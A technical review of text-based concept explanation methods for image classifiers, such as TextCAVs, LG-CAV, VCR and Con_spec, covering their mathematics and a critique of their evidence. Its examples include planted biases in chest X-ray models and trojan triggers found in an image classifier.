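Like CounTEX, TextCAVs has two maps between the classifier and CLIP, but each is a single linear layer. Let P carry the classifier's embedding f(x) into CLIP's space, and let Q carry CLIP's embeddings the other way. With g for CLIP's image encoder, the reconstruction loss on images is

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}}=\|Q(g(x))-f(x)\|^2+\|P(f(x))-g(x)\|^2$$

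A sentence t has no embedding in the classifier, so there is nothing for its mapped version to match. Nicolson and colleagues therefore added a cycle loss, a round-trip penalty like the one in CounTEX, but covering text as well:

$$L_{\mathrm{cyc}}=\|Q(P(f(x)))-f(x)\|+\|P(Q(g(x)))-g(x)\|+\|P(Q(E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t)))-E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t)\|$$

Only the last term involves text. It discourages Q from mapping different sentences to the same point, but it doesn't determine which point each sentence maps to, because the term would stay the same if Q rotated everything it mapped and P undid the rotation. The position of a sentence among the classifier's embeddings therefore depends on what Q learned from images.

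After training, the method needs only Q. The concept vector for a description c is

$$v_c=Q(E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c))$$

CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than ResNet-50's, so Q can't produce every direction in the classifier's space. No sentence will reveal a feature whose direction Q can't produce.

### Why a linear head needs no image

TextCAVs uses the same directional derivative as TCAV, the product of the class score's gradient and the concept vector. In general the gradient depends on the image. With a linear head it is the class's weight vector w_k everywhere, so the sensitivity of class k to concept c is

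$$S_{c,k}=w_k\cdot v_c$$

The gradient is the same for any input, and Nicolson and colleagues used an array of zeros to obtain it. Once Q is trained, the explanation depends only on the text and the classifier's weights.

Every image has the same derivative at such a layer, so the result describes a class rather than an individual prediction. A truck score can be highly sensitive to "snow" even when the truck in a given photograph is in a desert. The original TCAV score, the share of a class's images with a positive derivative, is also no longer meaningful, because each run scores either 0 or 1, as *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) notes. TextCAVs instead ranks concepts by the size of the derivative.

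On a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues tested concepts that a language model had proposed as parts, surroundings or broader categories of each class. The top concepts for "bullfrog" were American bullfrog, green frog and boreal toad, and those for "albatross" began with gannet and seagull. They took these results as a sign that the explanations were reliable. The lists show that Q maps words to roughly the right region. But the lists consist mostly of similar animals and objects, and a step towards "green frog" probably raises the scores of several frog classes. To find what separates class k from class j, an analyst would have to rank concepts by (w_k − w_j)·v_c.

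### What subtracting a neutral prompt would change

TextCAVs embeds the description alone, without the neutral prompt that CounTEX subtracts. With a linear map, the effect of that choice follows from a short calculation. Write e_c for the text embedding of concept c and e₀ for that of the neutral prompt. The new sensitivity is

$$S'_{c,k}=w_k\cdot\big(Q(e_c)-Q(e_0)\big)=S_{c,k}-S_{0,k}$$

S_{0,k}, the class's sensitivity to the neutral prompt, is the same for every concept. Suppose the truck score has sensitivities of 0.9 to "wheels", 0.7 to "road", 0.4 to "feathers" and 0.6 to the neutral prompt, "a photo of object". Subtracting the last from the others gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The order is the same, but "feathers" now counts against a truck. Its TCAV score, which depends only on the sensitivity's sign, would go from 1 to 0.

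The same argument applies to the modality gap. If text embeddings differ from image embeddings by a fixed offset, that offset adds the same amount to every concept's score for a class, so it can't affect their ranking. But it can affect comparisons between classes, because S_{0,k} differs by class. For example, the choice of neutral prompt may affect whether the truck score is more sensitive to wheels than the deer score is.

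Scaling the vectors to length one removes this protection, because it increases sensitivity most for the concepts that moved the embedding least. If the mapped differences for "wheels" and "road" have lengths 0.6 and 0.1, their sensitivities become 0.5 and 1.0, and "road" now ranks above "wheels". Mean-centring also leaves the ranking unchanged until the vectors are rescaled.

### A planted bias in chest X-rays

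In a harder test, Nicolson and colleagues deliberately built a fault into a classifier and checked whether TextCAVs would reveal it. They trained a ResNet-50 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with clinical reports, to recognise four conditions and the label "no finding". For the biased version, they removed every training patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device.

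Nicolson and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model of the same kind trained on biomedical images and texts. As concepts, they used 5,000 sentences drawn at random from the reports. For each class, they ranked the sentences by sensitivity and judged what share of the top 50 related to the condition. The results were as follows:

| Class | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.74 | 0.76 |
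| Atelectasis | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For atelectasis, the number of related sentences among the 50 fell from 28 to 2, while the number about support devices rose from 13 to 44. The top five were all about tubes and other devices. The other classes changed little, so the biased model's explanations hadn't become worse in general.

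The test results confirm that the biased model used the devices. Its AUROC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias as the training data, but only 0.68 on the ordinary test images, where the ordinary model scored 0.73. This evidence does not depend on TextCAVs or BiomedCLIP.

Even for the ordinary model, many top sentences had no obvious connection to the class. One of the top five for "no finding" described a fractured wire in the breastbone. Nicolson and colleagues suggested that the classifier may use unexpected features, the map between the two models may be imperfect, or the gradients may be noisy, but they couldn't tell which was responsible. Noisy gradients seem the least likely explanation in this experiment, since the gradient at the layer they used is the weight vector, which is the same for every image. The text itself is another possible source, which they didn't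 list. A report sentence can mention a catheter, an effusion and a collapsed lung, and its embedding won't show which of them produced the high score.

The experiment does not establish why 13 device sentences rank high for the ordinary model. Patients with a collapsed lung may well have tubes more often than other patients, so the ordinary model could have learned a weaker form of the same shortcut. The device sentences could also rank high because their embeddings resemble those of sentences about atelectasis. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem with concept vectors, in which a concept's score includes the contribution of the concepts it correlates with. The increase from 13 to 44 is clear when both models are available, but an analyst who had only the ordinary model could not tell whether 13 device sentences indicated a shortcut.

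A planted bias therefore shows that the method responds to a large change that the experimenters already know about. Trusting its results on an unknown model would also require knowing how often TextCAVs reports a dependence that isn't there, and how weak a dependence can be before the method misses it. Nicolson and colleagues tested only the maximum strength of bias, and compared one biased model with one ordinary model.

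### Finding implanted triggers in the SaTML competition

A competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) offered evidence on weaker faults. The organisers implanted 16 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan makes the network predict a particular wrong class when an image contains a trigger, which may be a small patch, a visual style or an ordinary object. Since the organisers know the triggers, they can check whether an explanation finds the true cause. They disclosed 12 triggers and kept four secret (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

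Nicolson's entry ranked concepts for each class by the difference between the trojaned network and an ordinary pretrained one:

$$D_{c,k}=S_{c,k}^{\mathrm{trojaned}}-S_{c,k}^{\mathrm{ordinary}}$$

Without this step, the top concepts for "drum" would presumably be things that resemble drums. The subtraction removes the sensitivities that both networks share and leaves the concepts that only the trojaned network is sensitive to. Alternatively, an expert could remove the expected concepts by hand and test new ones interactively.

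TextCAVs identified all four secret triggers: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". One of the other four entries, which used an image generator trained to produce likely triggers, also identified all four. The four trojans were fairly weak, with success rates between 18% and 40%, while the disclosed patches worked more than 90% of the time. So TextCAVs can find a fault that doesn't dominate a class, which the X-ray experiment alone couldn't show.

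The task was still easier than ordinary debugging. Entrants knew that each target class had a trigger and that it was a natural object, and they needed one good guess rather than an accurate list. They also had an ordinary network whose results they could subtract, whereas a hospital that suspects its classifier of using a shortcut will seldom have a copy trained without the shortcut.

The competition's other challenge was to help crowdworkers pick each disclosed trigger from eight options. TextCAVs came third, and the entry with the image generator set a new record. Casper and colleagues found that people still struggled to identify triggers based on visual style, such as a jaguar's coat or wood grain, with any of the methods.

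### Sensitivity for a single image

Yamauchi and colleagues made the direction depend on the photograph. Their method, FaithTrace, takes the direction in which the cosine with the text rises fastest. Let M be the linear map into CLIP's space, ĉ the text embedding and ẑ the mapped image embedding (both at length one), and s their cosine. Up to its length, the direction is

$$v(x)\propto M^{\top}(\hat c-s\,\hat z)$$

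The second term removes the part of the sentence's embedding that points the same way as the image's embedding. Two photographs of the same class can therefore give different rankings, even with a linear head. For a jay that a classifier had mistaken for a little blue heron, FaithTrace ranked "wetland habitat" first, and most training pictures of that heron show wetlands. Yamauchi and colleagues concluded that the background had caused the error, though they didn't replace the background to check.

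They also took larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the embedding's length, and measured confidence by the predicted class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. On ResNet-18, steps away from FaithTrace's top three descriptions lowered confidence by a total of 0.19 over six step sizes. Steps away from randomly drawn descriptions lowered it by 0.05, and steps towards them also lowered it slightly. This is expected with a linear head, because steps in opposite directions can each bring a different class closer to the predicted one. Both steps can therefore reduce the lead, but they can never both increase it. A drop in confidence after removing a concept is thus informative only when compared with the drop for random concepts. FaithTrace's descriptions produced a larger drop than random ones, although choosing them by the derivative gives FaithTrace an advantage here too.

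### LG-CAV: copying CLIP's scores instead of its vectors

One linear map has to serve every concept in TextCAVs. LG-CAV (language-guided CAV) drops the map and trains a separate vector for each concept inside the classifier's space. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, took a set R of 1,000 unlabelled probe images, half with the highest and half with the lowest CLIP similarity to the description. They then adjusted the vector v until its cosines with the classifier's embeddings matched CLIP's cosines for the same images:

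$$L=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\Big(\cos(v,f(x))-\cos(E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c),g(x))\Big)^2$$

This loss alone gave poor vectors, because cosines in the two models have different averages and spreads. Huang and colleagues therefore rescaled CLIP's cosines to match the classifier's average and spread. Suppose cosines average 0.20 in CLIP, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.50 in the classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP cosine of 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the target for the classifier is 0.75.

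They measured a vector's quality by how accurately it separated images with the concept from images without it, across 468 concepts from Broden. On ResNet18, ordinary CAVs scored 68.9%, and vectors from Moayeri and colleagues' linear map scored 70.0%. LG-CAV scored 67.2% without the rescaling and 74.9% with it. The score rose to 77.5% when they also averaged several prompts and gave more weight to probe images that represented the concept consistently.

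Huang and colleagues present LG-CAV as a way to avoid labelled data, but in this comparison they trained it on ten labelled images with each concept and ten without, as well as on CLIP's scores. The 77.5% is therefore not the accuracy of a vector made from text alone. They did train vectors without labels for 40 ImageNet classes. On ResNet18, the 100 highest-ranked test images contained 76% of the images counted as correct, which were the 50 that CLIP matched most closely to the description. This result shows how closely the vectors reproduced CLIP's matches, but not whether those matches were right.

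A more basic objection is that high accuracy may not mean a CAV represents the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary CAVs on ResNet50 for 148 object concepts from Broden. For each concept, they then trained a second vector whose positive examples were images the CAV had wrongly accepted. Although its training images did not contain the concept, the second vector detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For "car", the ordinary CAV responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. LG-CAV's gain of 8.5 points over ordinary CAVs on ResNet18 could therefore come partly from better detection of a concept's usual surroundings.

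Huang and colleagues' second measure is the average cosine between a concept vector and the weights of a class whose name is similar in meaning. LG-CAV raised it from 0.06 to 0.25 on ResNet18. This measure is also inconclusive, because it relies on the assumption that a classifier uses the concepts a language model associates with its class names, which is what a sensitivity test is supposed to find out.

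### Sensitivities checked against measured effects

A better test is to vary how much a model depends on a feature and see whether the sensitivity changes with it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) did this for Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), which resembles LG-CAV without the labels. VCR fits a linear regression that predicts CLIP's similarity scores from a model's activations, and uses the regression weights as the concept vector. The models tested take images and text and answer in words, so the sensitivity is the derivative of the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant".

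Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes with eight pairs of opposing features, such as red and green or square and circle. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, on training sets in which a feature's correlation with the label was set to one of five values between −1 and 1. They then measured how much each feature's presence changed the model's answer on balanced test images. Across 800 measurements, the correlation between this effect and the sensitivity measured by VCR was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but VCR failed for left versus right and top versus bottom.

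In this setting, VCR did slightly worse than simply correlating CLIP's concept strengths with the model's predictions. VCR did much better when Janizek and colleagues trained models on data where a feature went with the negative label, then examined them on images where it went with the positive one. It gave the correct sign for that feature in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for the correlation. The correlation wrongly suggested that the feature caused positive predictions, because the feature was present in the positive images. This is good evidence that a derivative can distinguish features a model uses from features that are merely present in the images.

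The concept names were less dependable. For two of the six successful pairs, the expected words had no significant effect, so Janizek and colleagues switched to words from the top of VCR's ranking. They used "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled shapes, and "bars" and "cube" for striped and solid ones. An analyst with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which substitute to choose.

The same problem arose with photographs of skin. The concepts that raised the predicted probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are spots of bleeding under the skin. But the images that best matched these directions showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin. For darker skin, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy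 with or without worked examples in the prompt. For lighter skin, they did so only without examples, as predicted from the VCR rankings. The sensitivity test had found a real shortcut, but identifying it as ink required looking at the images.

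## Con_spec: ordering two concepts within one image

Sensitivity tests measure how a class score responds to a concept. An engineer may instead want to state a rule that a classifier's embeddings should satisfy, such as that wheels should be stronger than ears in a picture of a truck, and have a program check it. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces Con_spec, a language for writing such rules. Its basic statement compares the strengths of two concepts in one image, so nobody has to choose a threshold above which a concept counts as present.

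### Rules about concepts and predictions

Con_spec has two basic statements. The ordering predicate con1 > con2 is true of an image if the first concept is stronger in it than the second. The statement predict(c) is true if the classifier assigns the image to class c. Users join these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", as in

$$\text{predict(truck)}\implies\text{wheels}>\text{ears}$$

An image satisfies this rule automatically if the classifier doesn't call it a truck. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that satisfies the rule as predicting "truck" for the right reasons. This is a stronger claim than the rule itself, which doesn't specify why the classifier predicts "truck".

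They also define hasCon, which is meant to express that an image contains a concept:

$$\text{hasCon}(con)=\bigwedge_{con_i\neq con}\left(con>con_i\right)$$

Taken literally, hasCon lets only one concept per image pass, because two concepts can't each be stronger than the other. A rule that begins "if the image has metallic and has wheels" would never apply. In practice, the test compares a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image, so "metallic" and "wheels" can both pass by being stronger than "ears" and "tail". Someone has to decide in advance which concepts are irrelevant to each image. Users can also put "not" in front of hasCon to state that an image lacks a concept, but this means only that at least one of the other concepts it is compared with is at least as strong.

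Mangal and colleagues compute each concept direction by averaging CLIP's text embeddings of about 70 captions, without a neutral prompt. Only six of the caption templates contain the word "object", as in "a photo containing a {} object". If every template applies to every concept, as their appendix describes, most captions for an adjective such as "tall" read like "a photo of a tall".

### Each ordering is a test along a text difference

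Write u for an image's embedding in CLIP's space, and q₁ and q₂ for the averaged caption embeddings of two concepts. The first concept is stronger when its cosine with u is larger:

$$\frac{u\cdot q_1}{\|u\|\,\|q_1\|}>\frac{u\cdot q_2}{\|u\|\,\|q_2\|}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u\cdot\left(\frac{q_1}{\|q_1\|}-\frac{q_2}{\|q_2\|}\right)>0$$

The length of u appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a single dot product between the image embedding and a difference of text embeddings. The second concept takes the place of CounTEX's neutral prompt. So "wheels > ears" tests which side of one flat boundary the image lies on, rather than testing for each concept separately.

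Suppose embeddings have three numbers, with (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "wheels" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "ears". Both have length one and share the third number, which could stand for being a photograph of an object. An image at (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) has a dot product of 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 with "wheels" and 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30 with "ears". Subtracting "ears" from "wheels" gives (0.6, −0.6, 0), and its dot product with the image is 0.24, the difference between 0.54 and 0.30. The subtraction cancels the shared third number, so no neutral prompt is needed to remove it.

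The part that nearly every image has, given by the third number, cancelled out because the two concepts had the same amount of it. It does not cancel when the amounts differ. Suppose "ears" is at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "tail" is at (0, 0.8, 0.6), so the difference between them is (0, −0.2, 0.2). An image at (0.5, 0, 0.3) gives no sign of ears or a tail, because its second number is zero. It still satisfies "ears > tail", because "ears" scores 0.24 and "tail" scores 0.18. The third number of the difference raises the score for "ears" relative to "tail" in nearly every image, whatever the image shows.

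Mean-centring the image can remove this lead. If the average image is (0.2, 0, 0.3), the centred image is (0.3, 0, 0) and both concepts score zero. But the tie depends on which images are averaged. If they included more animals, the average might be (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). The centred image would then be (0.3, −0.1, 0), and "ears" would lead again, with −0.06 against −0.08 for "tail". Mangal and colleagues' definition uses uncentred embeddings. It has no minimum margin, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.24.

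Subtracting a neutral prompt from both concepts would leave every ordering as it is, because it takes the same amount from both scores, as it would from the sensitivities in TextCAVs. But CounTEX also scales each difference to length one. Write c₁ and c₂ for the concept vectors at length one, e₀ for the neutral prompt, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the lengths of the two differences. The comparison becomes

$$\frac{u\cdot c_1}{\ell_1}-\frac{u\cdot c_2}{\ell_2}-u\cdot e_0\left(\frac{1}{\ell_1}-\frac{1}{\ell_2}\right)>0$$

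and the neutral prompt cancels only if the two lengths happen to be equal. This can reverse an ordering. For an image at (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), "tail" beats "ears" by 0.50 to 0.48. With (0, 0, 1) as the neutral prompt, the differences are (0, 0.8, −0.4) for "tail" and (0, 0.6, −0.2) for "ears", with lengths 0.89 and 0.63. After scaling, "ears" wins by 0.28 to 0.22. Two analysts who use the same CLIP model and the same captions can therefore disagree about which concept is stronger in a photograph.

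### RIVAL10 and its 522 orderings

Mangal and colleagues tried the language on RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had built from ImageNet. It has 26,484 photographs in ten classes, each drawn from two ImageNet classes. The trucks, for instance, are moving vans and articulated lorries, and the deer are gazelles and impalas. For every photograph, paid annotators marked which of 18 attributes they could see, such as wheels, horns or "metallic". The instructions told them to leave out attributes that the object probably has but the picture doesn't show. They also drew the outline of each attribute they had marked. (The 28 attributes in the Text-to-Concept experiments include colours, which are not among these 18.)

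Mangal and colleagues used the 18 attributes as their concepts. They called a concept relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images, and irrelevant otherwise. They then expected every relevant concept to be stronger than every irrelevant one. A class with r relevant concepts thus yields r × (18 − r) orderings. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, list the relevant concepts, and the products add up to the 522 orderings of the original study:

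| Class | Relevant concepts | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
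| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |

The 70% rule uses a concept's relevance to a class to set an expectation for every image in that class, but individual images may not match it. A relevant concept may be missing from up to 30% of the images, and an irrelevant one may be visible in up to 70%. For example, annotators made 5,317 marks on 2,667 frog photographs, but only "wet" is relevant to the class. Each photograph can have at most one mark for "wet", so at least 2,650 of the marks, or about half, are for concepts that should be weaker than "wet" in every frog photograph under the rule.

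### How often the orderings held

The classifier under study was a ResNet18 with an accuracy of 96.7% on RIVAL10. CLIP itself, used as a zero-shot classifier, reached 98.8%. For each class, Mangal and colleagues measured the satisfaction probability of each ordering on the test images. With D_c for the test images of class c, this is

$$P_c(con_1>con_2)=\frac{|\{x\in D_c:\ con_1>con_2\ \text{holds for}\ x\}|}{|D_c|}$$

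They did this first with CLIP's own image embeddings, then with the ResNet18's embeddings mapped linearly into CLIP's space. They report consistently high probabilities in both cases, except for truck orderings that involve "text", and take this as strong evidence that CLIP's concept directions are high quality.

The result looks weaker in light of a detail in the appendix. For formal verification, they kept only orderings that held on more than 95% of training images. When they verified CLIP itself, that left 37 of the 72 truck orderings and 32 of the 45 car orderings. At most twelve of the 35 dropped truck orderings involve "text", so at least 23 others presumably missed the threshold too, though some may have missed it narrowly.

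The orderings for one image are also far from independent, because they all come from a single ranking of 18 numbers. All 72 truck orderings hold exactly when the weakest relevant concept ranks above the strongest irrelevant one. The position of one relevant concept can therefore make twelve orderings hold or fail, and the position of "text" made twelve fail.

The "text" direction failed even though lettering is visible in more than 70% of the truck photographs, so a direction that responded to visible lettering should have done well. Captions like "a photo of many text" may produce a poor direction, or one that represents a page of print. But "text" is also the only relevant concept that isn't part of what people normally mean by a truck, so one would expect it to fail if CLIP's strengths reflected the usual description of a truck more than the contents of the photograph.

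For the ResNet18, the results also depend on the linear map. Mangal and colleagues fitted it on RIVAL10's training images, and its R² on the test images was 0.786, so it left about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained. They also cite a low mean squared error of 0.963, which is probably the same result in other units. The Text-to-Concept procedure they followed rescales embeddings to a variance of 4.5, and 1 − 0.963/4.5 is 0.786. The fit is better than the averages of 0.60 to 0.73 for ImageNet classifiers, but a good fit is easier to get on RIVAL10 because its ten classes are easily separated. Much of the variation among its images is between classes, so a map can score well by getting the class right.

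They give two photographs as proof that the map is imperfect. In one, CLIP recognises a plane, but the ResNet18 classifies it as a ship, and its embedding is still classified as a ship after being mapped into CLIP's space. In the other, a ship is misclassified as a frog in the same way. These cases show that the mapped embedding can lie far from CLIP's own. But this is useful for someone studying the ResNet18, because the map kept the classifier's mistakes instead of replacing them with CLIP's correct answers. The orderings computed from the mapped embedding therefore describe the ResNet18, at least in these two cases.

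### Checking a rule for every embedding in a region

Satisfaction probabilities cover only the photographs in the test set. Formal verification checks whether a rule holds for every embedding in some region, including embeddings that no photograph has produced. Mangal and colleagues could do this with little computation because both the prediction and the concept strengths depend on the image only through the classifier's embedding w = f(x). They prove that checking a rule on a set of images is equivalent to checking it on the embeddings of those images, so the solver does not have to analyze the encoder's many layers.

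To check "if truck is predicted, wheels > ears", the solver looks for a counterexample, which is an embedding that the head classifies as a truck even though ears are stronger. Let a_k and b_k be the head's weight vector and constant for class k, with M and d for the linear map, c₁ for "wheels" and c₂ for "ears". The solver then makes ε as large as possible subject to

$$\begin{aligned} & l_i\le w_i\le u_i && \text{for every number } i \text{ of the embedding}\\ & (a_{\text{truck}}-a_k)\cdot w+(b_{\text{truck}}-b_k)\ge 0 && \text{for every other class } k\\ & (Mw+d)\cdot(c_2-c_1)\ge\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

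The first line keeps w inside the region, the second makes "truck" the prediction, and the third makes ears stronger than wheels by at least ε. All three constraints are linear because the head is a single linear layer and the length of the mapped embedding cancels from the ordering. An off-the-shelf solver took at most a few seconds per rule. If the largest possible ε is below zero, no counterexample exists, so the rule is proved for the region. Otherwise, the largest ε measures how badly the rule can fail.

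The choice of region decides most of the outcome. Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds, each a box with a lowest and highest value for every number in the embedding:

- the smallest box around all images that the model assigns to the class
- the smallest box around the images that it assigns to the class correctly
- several smaller boxes per class, each around images that share a pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars)

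Violations were largest in the first kind of box and smaller in the second. They had expected this because a model is more likely to obey the rules where its predictions are correct. But the correctly classified images are a subset of the classified ones, so the second box lies inside the first, and the worst violation in a box can't be greater than the worst in a box that contains it. Dropping images at random would have had the same result. The third kind gave lower violations still, presumably for the same reason. In three of those boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, every rule held. Each contained the embedding of just one image, so the proof amounts to checking that image.

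CLIP did no better when they verified it as a classifier in its own right. For each class they drew a box around the average embedding, extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each dimension. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even in the smallest boxes. The worst violation, ε, grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the boxes widened. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so ε can't be a difference between cosines. The length of the embedding cancels from the constraint, so ε grows with that length as well as with the disagreement between the concepts. Dividing ε by the length would make the boxes easier to compare.

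The rules hold only in such small regions mostly because few directions in the embedding affect the prediction. With ten classes, the prediction depends on nine comparisons between "truck" and another class, so at most nine independent directions matter. The ResNet18's embedding has 512 dimensions, so one can move along at least 503 others without changing any of these comparisons. Unless the direction for "wheels > ears" is a combination of those nine, some of these movements weaken the ordering without changing the prediction, and going far enough reverses the ordering. A rule therefore holds only if the box is too small to allow a movement that far.

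Boxes also contain many embeddings that no image would produce. If two numbers in the embedding always rise and fall together, the images lie along a diagonal, but the box around them also includes the two corners off the diagonal. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of the box consists of such unrealistic embeddings. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to them, and say that describing the embeddings of realistic images mathematically is an open problem.

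For CLIP, they supported their choice of box by generating pictures from the average embedding for cars, and the pictures looked roughly like cars. These pictures are evidence about the centre of the box but not its corners. The boxes also may not contain many real images. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, fewer than one image in a billion would have all of them within two standard deviations of the average. Correlations between the numbers would raise that share, but probably not enough to make the box with 0.25 standard deviations a realistic sample of cars.

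A proof of the rule "if truck, then wheels > ears" over a realistic region would have been valuable because it would have shown that the truck prediction depends on the ordering there. The rule is logically the same as "if ears are at least as strong as wheels, then not truck", so no change to the embedding within that region could reverse the ordering and keep the prediction. Instead, the solver found embeddings classified as trucks in which ears are stronger than wheels. It is unknown whether any photograph could produce them.

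### Whether the "wheels" score depends on visible wheels

A more basic objection is that high satisfaction probabilities don't show that CLIP detects the concepts in an image. CLIP learned from captions, and captions that mention wheels usually accompany pictures of vehicles, so its "wheels" direction may respond to trucks in general, whether or not a wheel is in view. All 522 orderings would still hold in that case. A program that recognised the class of each photograph and then looked up the strengths in a table of typical attributes would satisfy every ordering every time without checking whether the photograph shows a wheel.

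A very high satisfaction probability can count against a direction. Suppose wheels are visible in 80% of a class's images and ears in none. A direction that responded only to visible wheels would rank wheels above ears in that 80%. In the other 20%, either concept could come first, and if wheels did so half the time, the ordering would hold in about 90% of all images. If the measured figure is 99%, something other than visible wheels is contributing to the ordering.

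Mangal and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that their verification is sound only relative to how the concept strengths are computed, and that those strengths have to agree with human understanding. They therefore validate the strengths statistically, using the satisfaction probabilities, and don't attempt to verify rules about concepts that CLIP represents badly. Since the strengths need this validation anyway, they argue, one can validate the mapped ResNet18 embeddings directly without proving that the map is faithful. This is a fair answer to the worry about the map, but it doesn't help with the worry about the class, because every ordering in the validation is a statement about a typical member of a class. Keeping only the orderings that hold in over 95% of images selects those that best fit the stereotype. Mangal and colleagues mention as an advantage that the procedure needs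 no concept labels for individual images, but without such labels it can't show whether a concept strength reflects visible wheels or only the idea of a truck.

The AUROC scores from Text-to-Concept have the same weakness. Moayeri and colleagues found that concept strengths predicted the part attributes in RIVAL10 almost perfectly, but they compared images across all ten classes. If the classes were equally large, and wheels were visible in 90% of the truck and car images and in no others, a score based only on whether an image showed a truck or a car would reach an AUROC of 0.99 for wheels.

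Another of their results suggests that the strengths do carry the class. They trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 concept strengths alone, and it was right 93.8% of the time. A linear classifier given the annotators' true labels reached 94.5%. The strengths predicted those labels with an average AUROC of only 0.8, so one would expect them to do noticeably worse than the labels themselves. That they hardly did suggests they hold information about the class beyond the attributes. (A linear layer can also combine many imprecise scores into an accurate one, which may explain some of it.)

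A classifier of this sort, which first scores an image on named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores, is called a concept bottleneck model, and researchers in the area call the problem leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that continuous concept scores can encode much more than the concepts, even when the concepts are unrelated to the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy remains. It found strong leakage in a bottleneck built on CLIP similarities, because the final layer predicted the class from the continuous scores. Con_spec's orderings discard the exact scores, which removes some of this information, but not a lead that one concept has over another in every truck image just because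 the image shows a truck.

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison needed to address the objection. They chose a class, a part that belongs to it and a second class without that part, for example the Ford Model T, "wheel" and turnstiles. They measured the average CLIP similarity between the part's name and the images in each of three groups. They did this for nine or ten combinations in each of three datasets (everyday objects, birds and monuments), drawing ten random samples for each. The scores are presumably cosines multiplied by 100.

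| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Share of comparisons in which images without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

On ImageNet, images with the part scored 4.53 points higher than images of the other class. Images of the right class without the part still scored 4.36 points higher, which is 96% of that difference. When used to detect the part within a class, the similarity had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. Kazmierczak and colleagues then built a corrected score that gives more weight to the components of CLIP whose activity overlaps with the part's location, which raised the AUROC to 0.596.

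These figures overstate the problem somewhat. As Kazmierczak and colleagues point out, the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the similarity. A close-up of a car's radiator may gain enough similarity from filling the frame to offset the missing wheels. Some of the parts are also obscure, such as a fountain pen's ink cartridge, and the labels for birds came from an automatic detector, which can miss things. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the strengths of single concepts and didn't compare two concepts in one image. Even so, if one concept usually leads the other by several points, a part whose visibility moves the score by 0.17 points will seldom change their order.

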